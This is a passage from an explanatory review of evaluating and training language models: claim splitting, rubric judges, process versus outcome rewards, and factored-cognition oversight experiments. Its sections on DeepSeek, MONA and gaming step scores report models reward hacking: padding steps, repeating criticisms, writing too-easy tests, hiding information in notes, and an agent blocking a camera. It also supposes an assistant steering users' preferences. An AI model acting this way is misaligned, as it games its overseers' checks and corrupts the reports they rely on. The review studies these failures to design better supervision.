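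For ChatGPT claims with four facts, the trained method made the verifier more confident but less accurate than FActScore's way of splitting claims did. This happened under all three ways of prompting the verifier, with accuracy falling from 84% to 65% under the first, from 84% to 75% under the second and from 81% to 51% under the third. But FActScore's figures may overstate how well it works. With one of the prompts, all four older ways of splitting claims scored exactly 83.5%. A verifier would get that score by rejecting everything if 83.5% of the claims were false, and the weakest-link rule that Lu and colleagues used makes rejection likely.

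Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the decomposer. They rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for passing a quality checklist that another model applied. They compared it with FActScore's prompt, Lu and colleagues' method, and VeriScore, a prompt that extracts only checkable claims. The results below are averages over six test settings. Macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100%, gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported texts.

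| Method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1.66 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.5% |

The best results came from a medium number of claims, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claim size, because Lu and colleagues' method ran with its original verifier, while Magomere and colleagues used a different one for their own decomposer. The results of Lu and colleagues' method on long chatbot answers still show a danger of splitting an answer into too few claims. It recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, which often contain a few false claims among many true ones.

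Training can also fit a decomposer too closely to its verifier. When the reward depended only on the verifier's verdicts and the formatting, the decomposer made fewer claims, and macro-F1 on a set of general knowledge questions fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. Magomere and colleagues also tested their finished decomposer with a verifier it hadn't trained with. It beat the untrained version of the same model in five of six settings, but its macro-F1 on the long chatbot answers was 18.7%, compared with 59.2% with the original verifier. Anyone who uses a trained decomposer should therefore test it with a second verifier.

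### When the answer leaves something out

A list of the claims in an answer can't include what the answer omits. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this matters by giving judges a reference answer and asking whether it fully supported, partly supported or didn't support a candidate answer. A correct but incomplete answer was to be labeled only partly supported.

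The judge either split the candidate answer into claims, split the reference answer into claims and looked for each one in the candidate, or gave an overall verdict without splitting either. In both datasets, half of the candidates copied the reference. The other half gave only part of the reference in ASQA, and were false answers, typically common misconceptions, in TruthfulQA. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

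| What the judge split | ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the candidate answer into claims, but 87% when it split the reference answer instead. The prompt for overall verdicts mentioned completeness and the first claim-by-claim prompt didn't, but adding a mention of completeness to the claim-by-claim prompt didn't close the gap.

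Zhang then labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine that were originally labelled incomplete. One of these gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. With the new labels, the order reversed for all three judges tested with every method. Splitting the candidate came first, the overall verdict second and splitting the reference last. The first two were only one or two answers apart, so this is weak evidence about which is better in general. But evaluators have to decide whether an omission is an error before choosing whether to split the candidate or the reference.

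### One overall grade or many criteria

Factual accuracy is only part of what makes an answer good. To assess clarity, usefulness or how well an answer follows instructions, a model judge can give one overall grade or score each criterion in a rubric separately. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), notes that a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it or help anyone diagnose a fault, but that scoring criteria separately isn't always better.

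*RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, supports using separate criteria. It compared a judge that gave an overall score with one that answered yes-or-no questions, and measured how closely each agreed with six clinical experts. Agreement on total scores was 0.291 for the overall-score judge and 0.876 for the yes-or-no judge, where 1 is perfect.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when judges assessed how well answers followed instructions. Three experts gave each answer an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The study measured how closely the judges' ranking of the answers matched the experts', on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o's overall scores reached 0.536. Its answers to the yes-or-no questions reached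 0.464 when each question had its own call, but only 0.167 when one prompt contained all of them, because the model then tended to answer yes to everything.

Results for student essays were mixed. On one essay topic, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more on four of five separate criteria than on the overall grade, but on two other topics it agreed less on every criterion. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also reports the highest agreement for an overall grade, and no more than 0.321 for six separate dimensions. Those figures come from different sets of essays, though, and separate scores did better on a third set.

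Putting all the criteria in one prompt may be less of a problem for newer judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging the whole rubric at once with judging each criterion separately, and found a clear difference in accuracy in only four combinations of judge and dataset.

Huynh and colleagues also measured the two kinds of agreement against different targets, comparing overall scores with the experts' overall scores and answers to separate questions with the experts' answers to those questions. The experts' own overall scores and separate answers agreed at only 0.534, so a judge could match the experts on every question and still rank the responses quite differently from the experts' overall scores.

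### What the criteria ask for

The health study leaves open whether the improvement came from splitting the judgement or from having better criteria. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by presenting the same criteria in different forms. Claude models judged security reports about invented computer systems whose weaknesses the researchers knew. With six hand-written checks, the judge passed 96% of correct reports when it answered the checks one by one and 98% when it read them as a paragraph. With 12 model-written checks, it passed 4% of correct reports either way. Many of those checks required things the task hadn't, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses.

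The form mattered more in a second test, on answers and summaries that human annotators had checked against their source passages. With a free verdict, the judge passed 81% of the faithful ones and failed 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten separate checks that all had to pass, it failed 95% of the unfaithful ones but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. When it read the same ten checks as one paragraph, it passed 75% of the faithful ones. The questions required the writer to combine several passages, and one check, which forbade any conclusion the source didn't directly support, failed more than half of the faithful answers to them.

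Much of this strictness comes from the weakest-link rule. In the security test, another set of model-written checks accepted 5.6% of correct reports when a report had to pass every check, and 69.4% when it could fail one. Having a model reword the checks over three rounds did not change the 5.6% figure.

Missing criteria cause the opposite error. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a free verdict on the security reports, it passed every one that missed a serious weakness, because it wasn't prompted to look for omissions. Two of the hand-written checks caught 52% of flawed reports, four caught 74%, and all six caught every one. A broad question can also catch flaws that the rubric's author didn't foresee. One rubric included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and this question caught all the unexpected omissions. When Asgari and colleagues had models review the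 rubric, the models deleted the question as too vague, and the share of unexpected omissions caught fell to between 8% and 25%.

If several criteria cover the same flaw, an average counts it several times. Suppose summaries are scored on six criteria, including correct dates, agreement with the source and no unsupported statements. A summary with one wrong date would fail those three and score 50%. A summary that leaves out the main finding might fail only one criterion and score 83%, though most readers would find it less useful.

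Lists of atomic claims can have the same problem. FActScore's prompt often produces one claim that a person earned a degree, another that it was in mathematics and a third that adds the university. If the person earned no degree, one mistake counts three times. *Prosa* (2026) describes a method that splits broad rubric criteria and then removes overlapping or conflicting ones. Asgari and colleagues instead divide the credit, so if three checks fail the same report, each gets a third. They also count the flaws that only one check caught, so that the rubric's author can see what would be lost by deleting that check.

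Equal weights can distort a rubric score, just as they can distort a score for steps. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is one reason separate questions did worse than overall scores in their instruction test.

### Passing every criterion

A text can also do well on every criterion and still be poor. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model judge gave every system's lesson activities nearly full marks on several criteria. Expert teachers described clear differences in how creative and useful the activities were, but their numerical ratings were also inconclusive, so a better judge using the same rubric probably wouldn't have helped. An evaluator can look for such cases by also asking for an overall grade, then reading the texts where it differs from the criterion scores.

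In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, the judge GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on individual criteria about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.605 and 0.589, on a scale that corrects for chance). This is good evidence that the model can replace an expert in checking whether an answer meets a criterion, but the comparison didn't test whether an answer that meets most of the criteria is good advice.

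*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which uses rubric scores to train models that write research plans, compared AI judges with human experts on both whole plans and single criteria. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts on which plan was better in 75.3% of cases. On single criteria, the judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the failures that experts found, but they also failed plans on criteria that the experts thought the plans had met, so a judge can be good at finding faults and still give plans lower scores than experts would.

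Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split rubrics into smaller criteria and clarified them without seeing any human grades. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges had the official answer, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference, while removing the official answer made their grades drift. The study measured that drift against the judges' own consensus, so it shows what keeps judges consistent but doesn't establish what makes their grades correct.

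A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts but at most 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't simply guessing, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups apparently valued different things in a summary, so the judge's agreement with one of them doesn't show which summaries are better for a particular reader.

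## Rewarding each step or only the final answer

Developers use scores to train models as well as to compare them, so the choice between scoring only the final answer (outcome supervision) and scoring each step (process supervision) affects what a model learns.

### How reward models score steps

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats an outcome reward model, which scores only the complete answer, as a process reward model that scores the whole answer as a single step.

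An outcome reward model and a process reward model can have the same design. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models to print "correct" or "incorrect" after each line of a solution. For the outcome reward model, every line had the same label, which depended on whether the final answer was right. For the process reward model, each line's label depended on whether all the lines so far were right.

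People can supply the step labels. Uesato and colleagues had annotators find the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. Human labelling takes a lot of expert time, and the labels contain errors. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, note that the project behind PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, accepted annotators who agreed with reference labels just over 75% of the time.

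A cheaper method, which Wang and colleagues used for their Math-Shepherd dataset, estimates a step's value from sampled continuations. A program cuts the solution off after the step, and a model finishes it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This method requires a known answer and a lot of computation, but no annotators. As Pisano and Navigli point out, it measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is correct. A model that writes 3 × 4 = 13 may correct the error in most continuations, which gives the wrong step a high score, while a correct first step towards a difficult proof may get a low one.

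Pisano and Navigli avoided both problems by using planning puzzles, for which a program can calculate the best move. They graded about a million steps on a five-point scale, from 0 for an impossible move to 1 for an optimal one. Adding these graded steps to the usual training data improved reward models on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. However, the method can only label steps in problems that a planning program can solve.

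To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores with an aggregation rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that the steps are correct. One can also take the lowest score, which is a form of weakest-link rule, or the score after the last step. For these three invented solutions, each rule prefers a different one:

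| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.96 | 0.66 | **0.96** | 0.96 |
| 0.95, then 0.50, then 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.50 | **0.98** |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the labels mean. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. If each score is the chance that everything so far is correct, as with Uesato and colleagues' labels, the last score is already the chance that the whole solution is correct, and multiplying would count an early mistake again at every later step. With labels from sampled continuations, the last score estimates whether the answer is right, as an outcome reward model does. Using the minimum avoids penalising a solution just for having many steps, but the minimum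 isn't the probability of any specific event.

### Two experiments in mathematics

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote its own solutions and trained on the ones that reached the right answer. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

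The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a step that human annotators judged to be wrong. One such solution was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer, 12.

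| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Final answer wrong | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on human solutions made little difference to the final answers but a large difference to the reasoning. But the figures for wrong steps are noisy. Annotators checked 200 problems per model, and the 11.4% in the second row would be 4.8% if both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, or 18.0% if one was enough.

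The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. When they used the outcome reward model to train the version without human solutions, that version's rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps could be more useful for getting a good result.

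Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. For the PRM800K dataset, annotators labelled 800,000 solution steps as good, neutral or bad. A model then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model selected one solution per problem. The process reward model selected a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both, with a large process reward model in place of the annotators, and step labels again gave better results.

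The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues' process reward model also did slightly better on final answers (14.1% wrong against 14.8%), and it was trained on only 9,856 step labels, about an eightieth as many as PRM800K contains. It had also started as a copy of the outcome reward model, which made the two more alike. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. When a three-line solution ends in a wrong answer, only a few steps could contain the mistake, so the outcome label is nearly as informative as step labels would be. A long solution to a competition problem has many more steps where the mistake could be. Neither study varied the difficulty and the number of labels separately, so their relative importance is unclear.

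### What DeepSeek did instead

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training method that many others have since copied, in which the reward for reasoning problems depends mainly on the final answer. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, then calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

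advantage = (*r* − average *r* of the group) / (standard deviation of *r* in the group)

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, DeepSeek's reasons were that small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, and that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the designers intended.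 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a case with a different reward model, which scored whole answers for helpfulness. Training a model to score well on it could raise the scores while making performance on complex reasoning worse.

DeepSeek's experience is compatible with Lightman and colleagues' result because the two groups used reward models differently. In the MATH experiment, Lightman and colleagues used theirs to choose among solutions that another model had already written, and that model wasn't trained on the choices. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained keeps adjusting to whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. A reward model can therefore be good enough to choose among solutions but too easy to exploit in training. Uesato and colleagues trained against a process reward model without this problem, but for at most five rounds and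 on much easier problems.

Step labels were also less necessary where a program could check the final answer. Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome supervision when "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and process supervision otherwise. Mathematics problems with known answers have such a metric if only the answer matters.

### Wrong steps in right answers

Giving every token of an answer the same advantage rewards bad steps in good answers and penalises good steps in bad ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, and had a language model judge each step. They counted the text under each of Qwen3-8B's own numbered headings as one step, and solutions averaged about five steps.

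| Solutions | Steps | Steps judged wrong | Steps judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1,928 | 350 (18.2%) | 1,578 (81.8%) |
| Wrong answer | 3,252 | 1,630 (50.1%) | 1,622 (49.9%) |

Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. These figures depend on the judge, which assessed each step in light of the previous ones. This method might count a correct calculation as right even if it uses a wrong number from an earlier step, whereas Uesato and colleagues' rule would label it wrong. The judge also found no mistake in 18 solutions with wrong answers. Unless those solutions were incomplete, either the judge missed a mistake or the official answer was wrong.

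Whether training on final answers teaches the model a bad step depends on how often the step appears in right answers compared with wrong ones, so the percentages don't mean that the model learns 18.2% of its mistakes. Suppose a bad step occurs in 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. In the group of eight above, the right answers reinforce it by an average of 2 × 0.2 × 1.73 = 0.69, and the wrong answers discourage it by 6 × 0.6 × 0.58 = 2.09, so over many problems the model learns to avoid it. The misdirected rewards mostly add noise, which slows learning. They do lasting harm only when a bad step is as common in right answers as in wrong ones, as might happen with a habit like skipping a justification.

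Xie and colleagues tried to remove the noise with step-wise rubric rewards. They wrote a rubric for each problem by having GPT-5 compare correct and flawed solutions. A judge then matched each criterion to a step, and only the tokens of that step received the reward or penalty. The usual reward for the final answer still applied. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% when the whole answer received one rubric score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 75.8% and 73.1%. The smaller model tended to gain more on tests with more steps per solution, which fits the idea that a single reward is less informative about a long answer.

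### Where one step ends and the next begins

Xie and colleagues' method depends on the headings. When they removed the instruction to write in numbered steps, the average fell to 67.9%. Most text has no such headings, so a developer must decide where to divide it.

The simplest way to split a solution into steps is to cut at line breaks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that this can make a reward model penalise valid reasoning because of an awkward cut. If a line ends with "the train covers 120 km in two hours, so" and the speed comes on the next line, the reward model has to score half a sentence. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) argues that line breaks often don't mark decisions. It cuts where the model writing the solution is unsure what to write next, reasoning that the important choices are made there.

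*PRPO* (2026) does something similar with *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It cuts at the highest spikes but requires a minimum distance between them. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that cutting only at high-entropy tokens made the steps far too short, so its version of the rule required at least 200 tokens per step. Its own method, which checks a model's confidence while the model is still writing, cuts between paragraphs instead. Cuts based on confidence also depend on the model and its stage of training, so the same text can have different steps for a different model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* favors cutting by meaning, with models learning to mark where each unit of reasoning ends.

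Even if the reward model is equally good at judging large and small steps, the number of steps a solution is divided into can change its score. Suppose the model gives every sound step 0.95, and a solution passes if the product of its step scores is above 0.7. A sound solution scores 0.86 and passes when divided into three steps, but scores 0.63 and fails when divided into nine. If the score is instead the share of correct steps, finer division raises the score of a solution with one mistake, from 67% with three steps to 89% with nine. Scores from a process reward model are therefore comparable only if the solutions were divided into steps in the same way.

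### Step rewards on small models

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) compared step and answer rewards directly by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. A program, rather than a learned reward model, compared the calculations in each solution with those in the reference solution, and the step reward was the share that matched. The paper also combined this step reward with a reward for the final answer.

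| Weight on steps | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% (final answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards led to accuracy ten points higher than final-answer rewards but less valid reasoning, the opposite of what Uesato and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says that step rewards made the steps more valid. The reasoning was probably less valid because the program checked the numbers but not the logic. A solution that repeated or contradicted itself could still earn credit for each calculation that matched the reference, and the model trained only on step rewards wrote the most unnecessary steps. The reference calculations usually end with the answer, so the step reward depended partly on the answer.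 Each result comes from a single training run, and the figures for valid reasoning, 22% and 40%, represent only 10 and 18 of 45 solutions.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues tried many kinds of step rewards on small models and reported that none was effective (*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, November 2025). They trained three models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters to work out restaurant prices from a list of clues and to draw logical conclusions. About half of the questions had no answer, which the models had to recognise. To reward individual steps, they split the reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks or special tags, and scored each step with a model judge, by matching intermediate values or by entropy. They give no figures for these attempts, so it is unclear how close any came to working.

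Rewarding final answers didn't work on the price questions either. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the questions. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of the model's own attempts worked much better, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.3% on the price questions. Uesato and colleagues counted learning from worked solutions as process supervision. By that definition, the failures are evidence against step scores but not against other ways of supervising the reasoning.

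### What final results can teach in principle

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked whether final results contain enough information to replace step labels. In their model, each step has a hidden reward, and the result of a run is the sum of its step rewards. With enough runs, a learner can look for the step rewards whose sums best match the results, much as one could work out a shop's prices from receipts that list only the items and the total. It can then train as if someone had labelled the steps.

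They prove a limit on how wrong this can go. Suppose there are *n* recorded runs of *H* steps each, and *N* candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of a new strategy differs from its true value by no more than a constant times

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*N*/δ) / *n*)

The error shrinks as the number of runs grows. With only final results, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many runs for the same guarantee, so the number of runs needed grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

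*C* measures coverage, or how well the recorded runs represent what the new strategy would do. It is the largest ratio between how often the new strategy takes an action in a given situation and how often the old one did. *C* is small when every move the new strategy relies on appears reasonably often in the old data, even if those moves never appeared together in one run. Suppose the old strategy chose left or right at random ten times in each run, and the new one always goes left. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, each left turn is twice as common under the new strategy, so *C* is 2, even though the full sequence of ten left turns is 1,024 times as common. Researchers had assumed that learning from final results required coverage of complete sequences, which would make it impractical for long tasks.

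The theorem's guarantee may be too weak to be useful for language models. A model's situation at each step is normally all the text so far, so the last situation contains the complete sequence of choices. The two kinds of coverage are then the same, and *C* can be enormous. Process supervision normally relies on the same coverage, so its guarantee may be too weak as well, and outcome supervision is still not much worse by comparison.

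The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound. If only the final answer counts, the true reward is zero for every step except the last. A learner could recover this reward perfectly and still accept the solution with two days in a day.

In a second result, on labels from sampled continuations, Jia and colleagues prove that the best reward for a step is how much it changes the chance of success, which they call the advantage, rather than the chance of success after it. Suppose one step raises the chance from 20% to 50%, and another lowers it from 90% to 80%. The second step would earn more if the reward were the chance of success afterwards, even though it made success less likely. Rewarding the change gives the first step +30 points and the second −10.

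### The safety argument for supervising process

Some arguments for process supervision concern safety rather than accuracy. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of Ought, argued that developers should supervise how a system reaches its results, because a system that optimises only for results may find harmful or incomprehensible ways of getting them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report, which might gradually steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action gets no credit for making users easier to please later, so training doesn't encourage such steering.

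Scoring each step is not enough for this to work, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an action also gets credit for the rewards that come after it. A model trained on step scores could still learn to take an early step that makes later steps easier to score well on. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by treating every step as a separate episode when they trained with their process reward model.

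Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The model trains on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It gets no reward for what happens later. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, training creates no incentive to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

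In one of their experiments, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the reward depends on whether the program passes. In the login repair, the equivalent would be an agent writing a single test for empty passwords and then a repair that passes it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it didn't, because the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and whether the program later passed didn't affect the reward for the tests. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results in two other settings, one in which a model could hide information in its notes for a later step and a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera.

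MONA makes the model somewhat less capable, because the model won't learn a good move if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. It also protects only against tricks that take several steps, so a single step can still fool the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider that an easier problem to deal with.

### How models game step scores

Some of the tricks exploit the granularity itself. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average score of the steps and 60% to an overall verdict. The models learned to divide simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution that fails overall and has one wrong step in four earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, but if the model pads it to 20 steps, it earns 0.38 for the same mistake. The training reward kept rising, but this scheme produced the least accurate models of the four tested. The best scheme used the step scores differently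 and reached 44.0% accuracy, about three points above a reward based on the overall verdict alone, so the padding came from averaging the step scores rather than from using them at all.

Models can also end up using fewer steps. When Xie and colleagues left out the part of their method that compares each step with the same step in other solutions, the model came to write everything as one step, and its average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

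*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge answers, with a process reward for criticisms that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model kept repeating the same criticism. The process reward went up while the reward for correct verdicts went down. The researchers had to make the program that compared the criticisms check for repetition first.

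Coarser scores don't prevent such tricks. When Xie and colleagues trained a model with one rubric score per answer, its average number of self-correction phrases per response rose from 0.9 to 25.4, apparently because the rubric rewarded visible effort. With step-wise rewards, the average was 14.8.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps will have weaknesses of this kind and proposes replacing it with a program that checks each step against a formal specification. Such checks are hard to exploit but limited in scope. A program can confirm that a step returns a number where the next step needs one, but the number may still be wrong.

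A model's written steps can also differ from its internal computation. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, no one can verify that the answer depended on that reasoning. Rewarding good steps then means rewarding good descriptions of steps, whether or not the model used them. The answer is more closely tied to the written steps when separate calls do the parts of a task and each call receives only the previous result, because later calls can use only what earlier ones passed on.

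## Experiments in which each judge sees only a part

Giving each worker only one piece of a task might also let people check work that is too large for any one of them. For example, hundreds of readers could each check a few claims from a very long report against the evidence provided for them, and an aggregation rule would combine their verdicts. This is one proposal for *scalable oversight*, the set of methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided.

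The proposal rests on the *factored cognition hypothesis*. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe it as the idea that people can solve complex intellectual tasks by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original. This means that if the task is a hard physics problem, someone must be able to do a subtask without having seen the problem or knowing that it is about physics. Most teamwork doesn't meet this strict condition, because colleagues usually know what their project is for.

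Ought also wanted small, independent pieces because developers could record how people handle thousands of small questions and train a model to imitate them. Many copies of that model can then work together on larger questions. Paul Christiano's proposal for AI alignment, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats this cycle by training each new model to imitate a group of copies of the previous one. The hope is that people can trust the whole group because they can inspect every small piece of its work. If important tasks can't be divided this way, developers will be tempted to use systems that nobody can inspect as closely.

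### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

Ought began by dividing problem-solving among people. In seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, groups of seven to ten participants worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one small part of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further. Ought (2018) reported that questions one person can answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought expected participants to become reliable with more practice and time, but doubted that these questions had tested the hardest part of factored cognition.

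Goldhaber and Evans had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, the mathematics collection that Holmes and Schmitt used to test the exponential curve. The first player spent ten minutes writing notes and code, then handed them to a second player who had not seen the work, and so on. Altogether, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

That success rate is not as bad as it sounds, because many relays got no more working time than a single programmer would have needed. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relays averaged 72 minutes (48 hours over 40 problems). Goldhaber and Evans think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they didn't run a rigorous comparison.

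One participant sometimes needed the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The same person made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay passed through 41 players and failed, probably in part because of a mistake in one line of code. Finding such a mistake often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and none of the players had time to do that.

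### Whether problems divide well

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, cited the relay in a deliberately one-sided argument against factored cognition. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually someone would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans, however, describe at least one problem on which players did build on each other's work and got the right answer. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked in a company would have predicted the failure. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both. He accepted that some problems divide well, as on assembly lines. But using factored cognition to align AI would require people to divide almost every problem, and one subproblem that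 they couldn't divide might block the rest.

Other researchers replied that companies are a poor guide, because employees have different interests and compete for credit, while copies of one model could share a goal. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had trouble coordinating. Another reply was that if every worker can delegate two subquestions, 100 levels of delegation would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which might have strategies that no human organisation has. Wentworth saw no reason to expect this to help, since organisations seem to get worse as they grow.

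He was more receptive to the point that copies of a model need to work out only once how to cooperate, while a company has to teach every employee. For example, Meyerson and colleagues got a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi using the same instructions for every model call. But people already knew how to divide that puzzle, and Wentworth's objection concerns problems that nobody knows how to divide.

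One of the critics predicted before the relay that ten-minute turns would be too short for a hard problem, and would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The relay used only ten-minute turns, so it can't show whether the volunteers were bad at dividing problems or the pieces were too small.

### Dividing the checking instead

Ought had already changed its approach by then. In March 2019 it decided to let experts produce whole answers and to divide only the evaluation, an approach it called *factored evaluation* (*What we do and why*, 2019). Checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one, and if experts can already give good answers, those answers don't need to be reproduced from small pieces. The verdicts could also serve as rewards for training a model.

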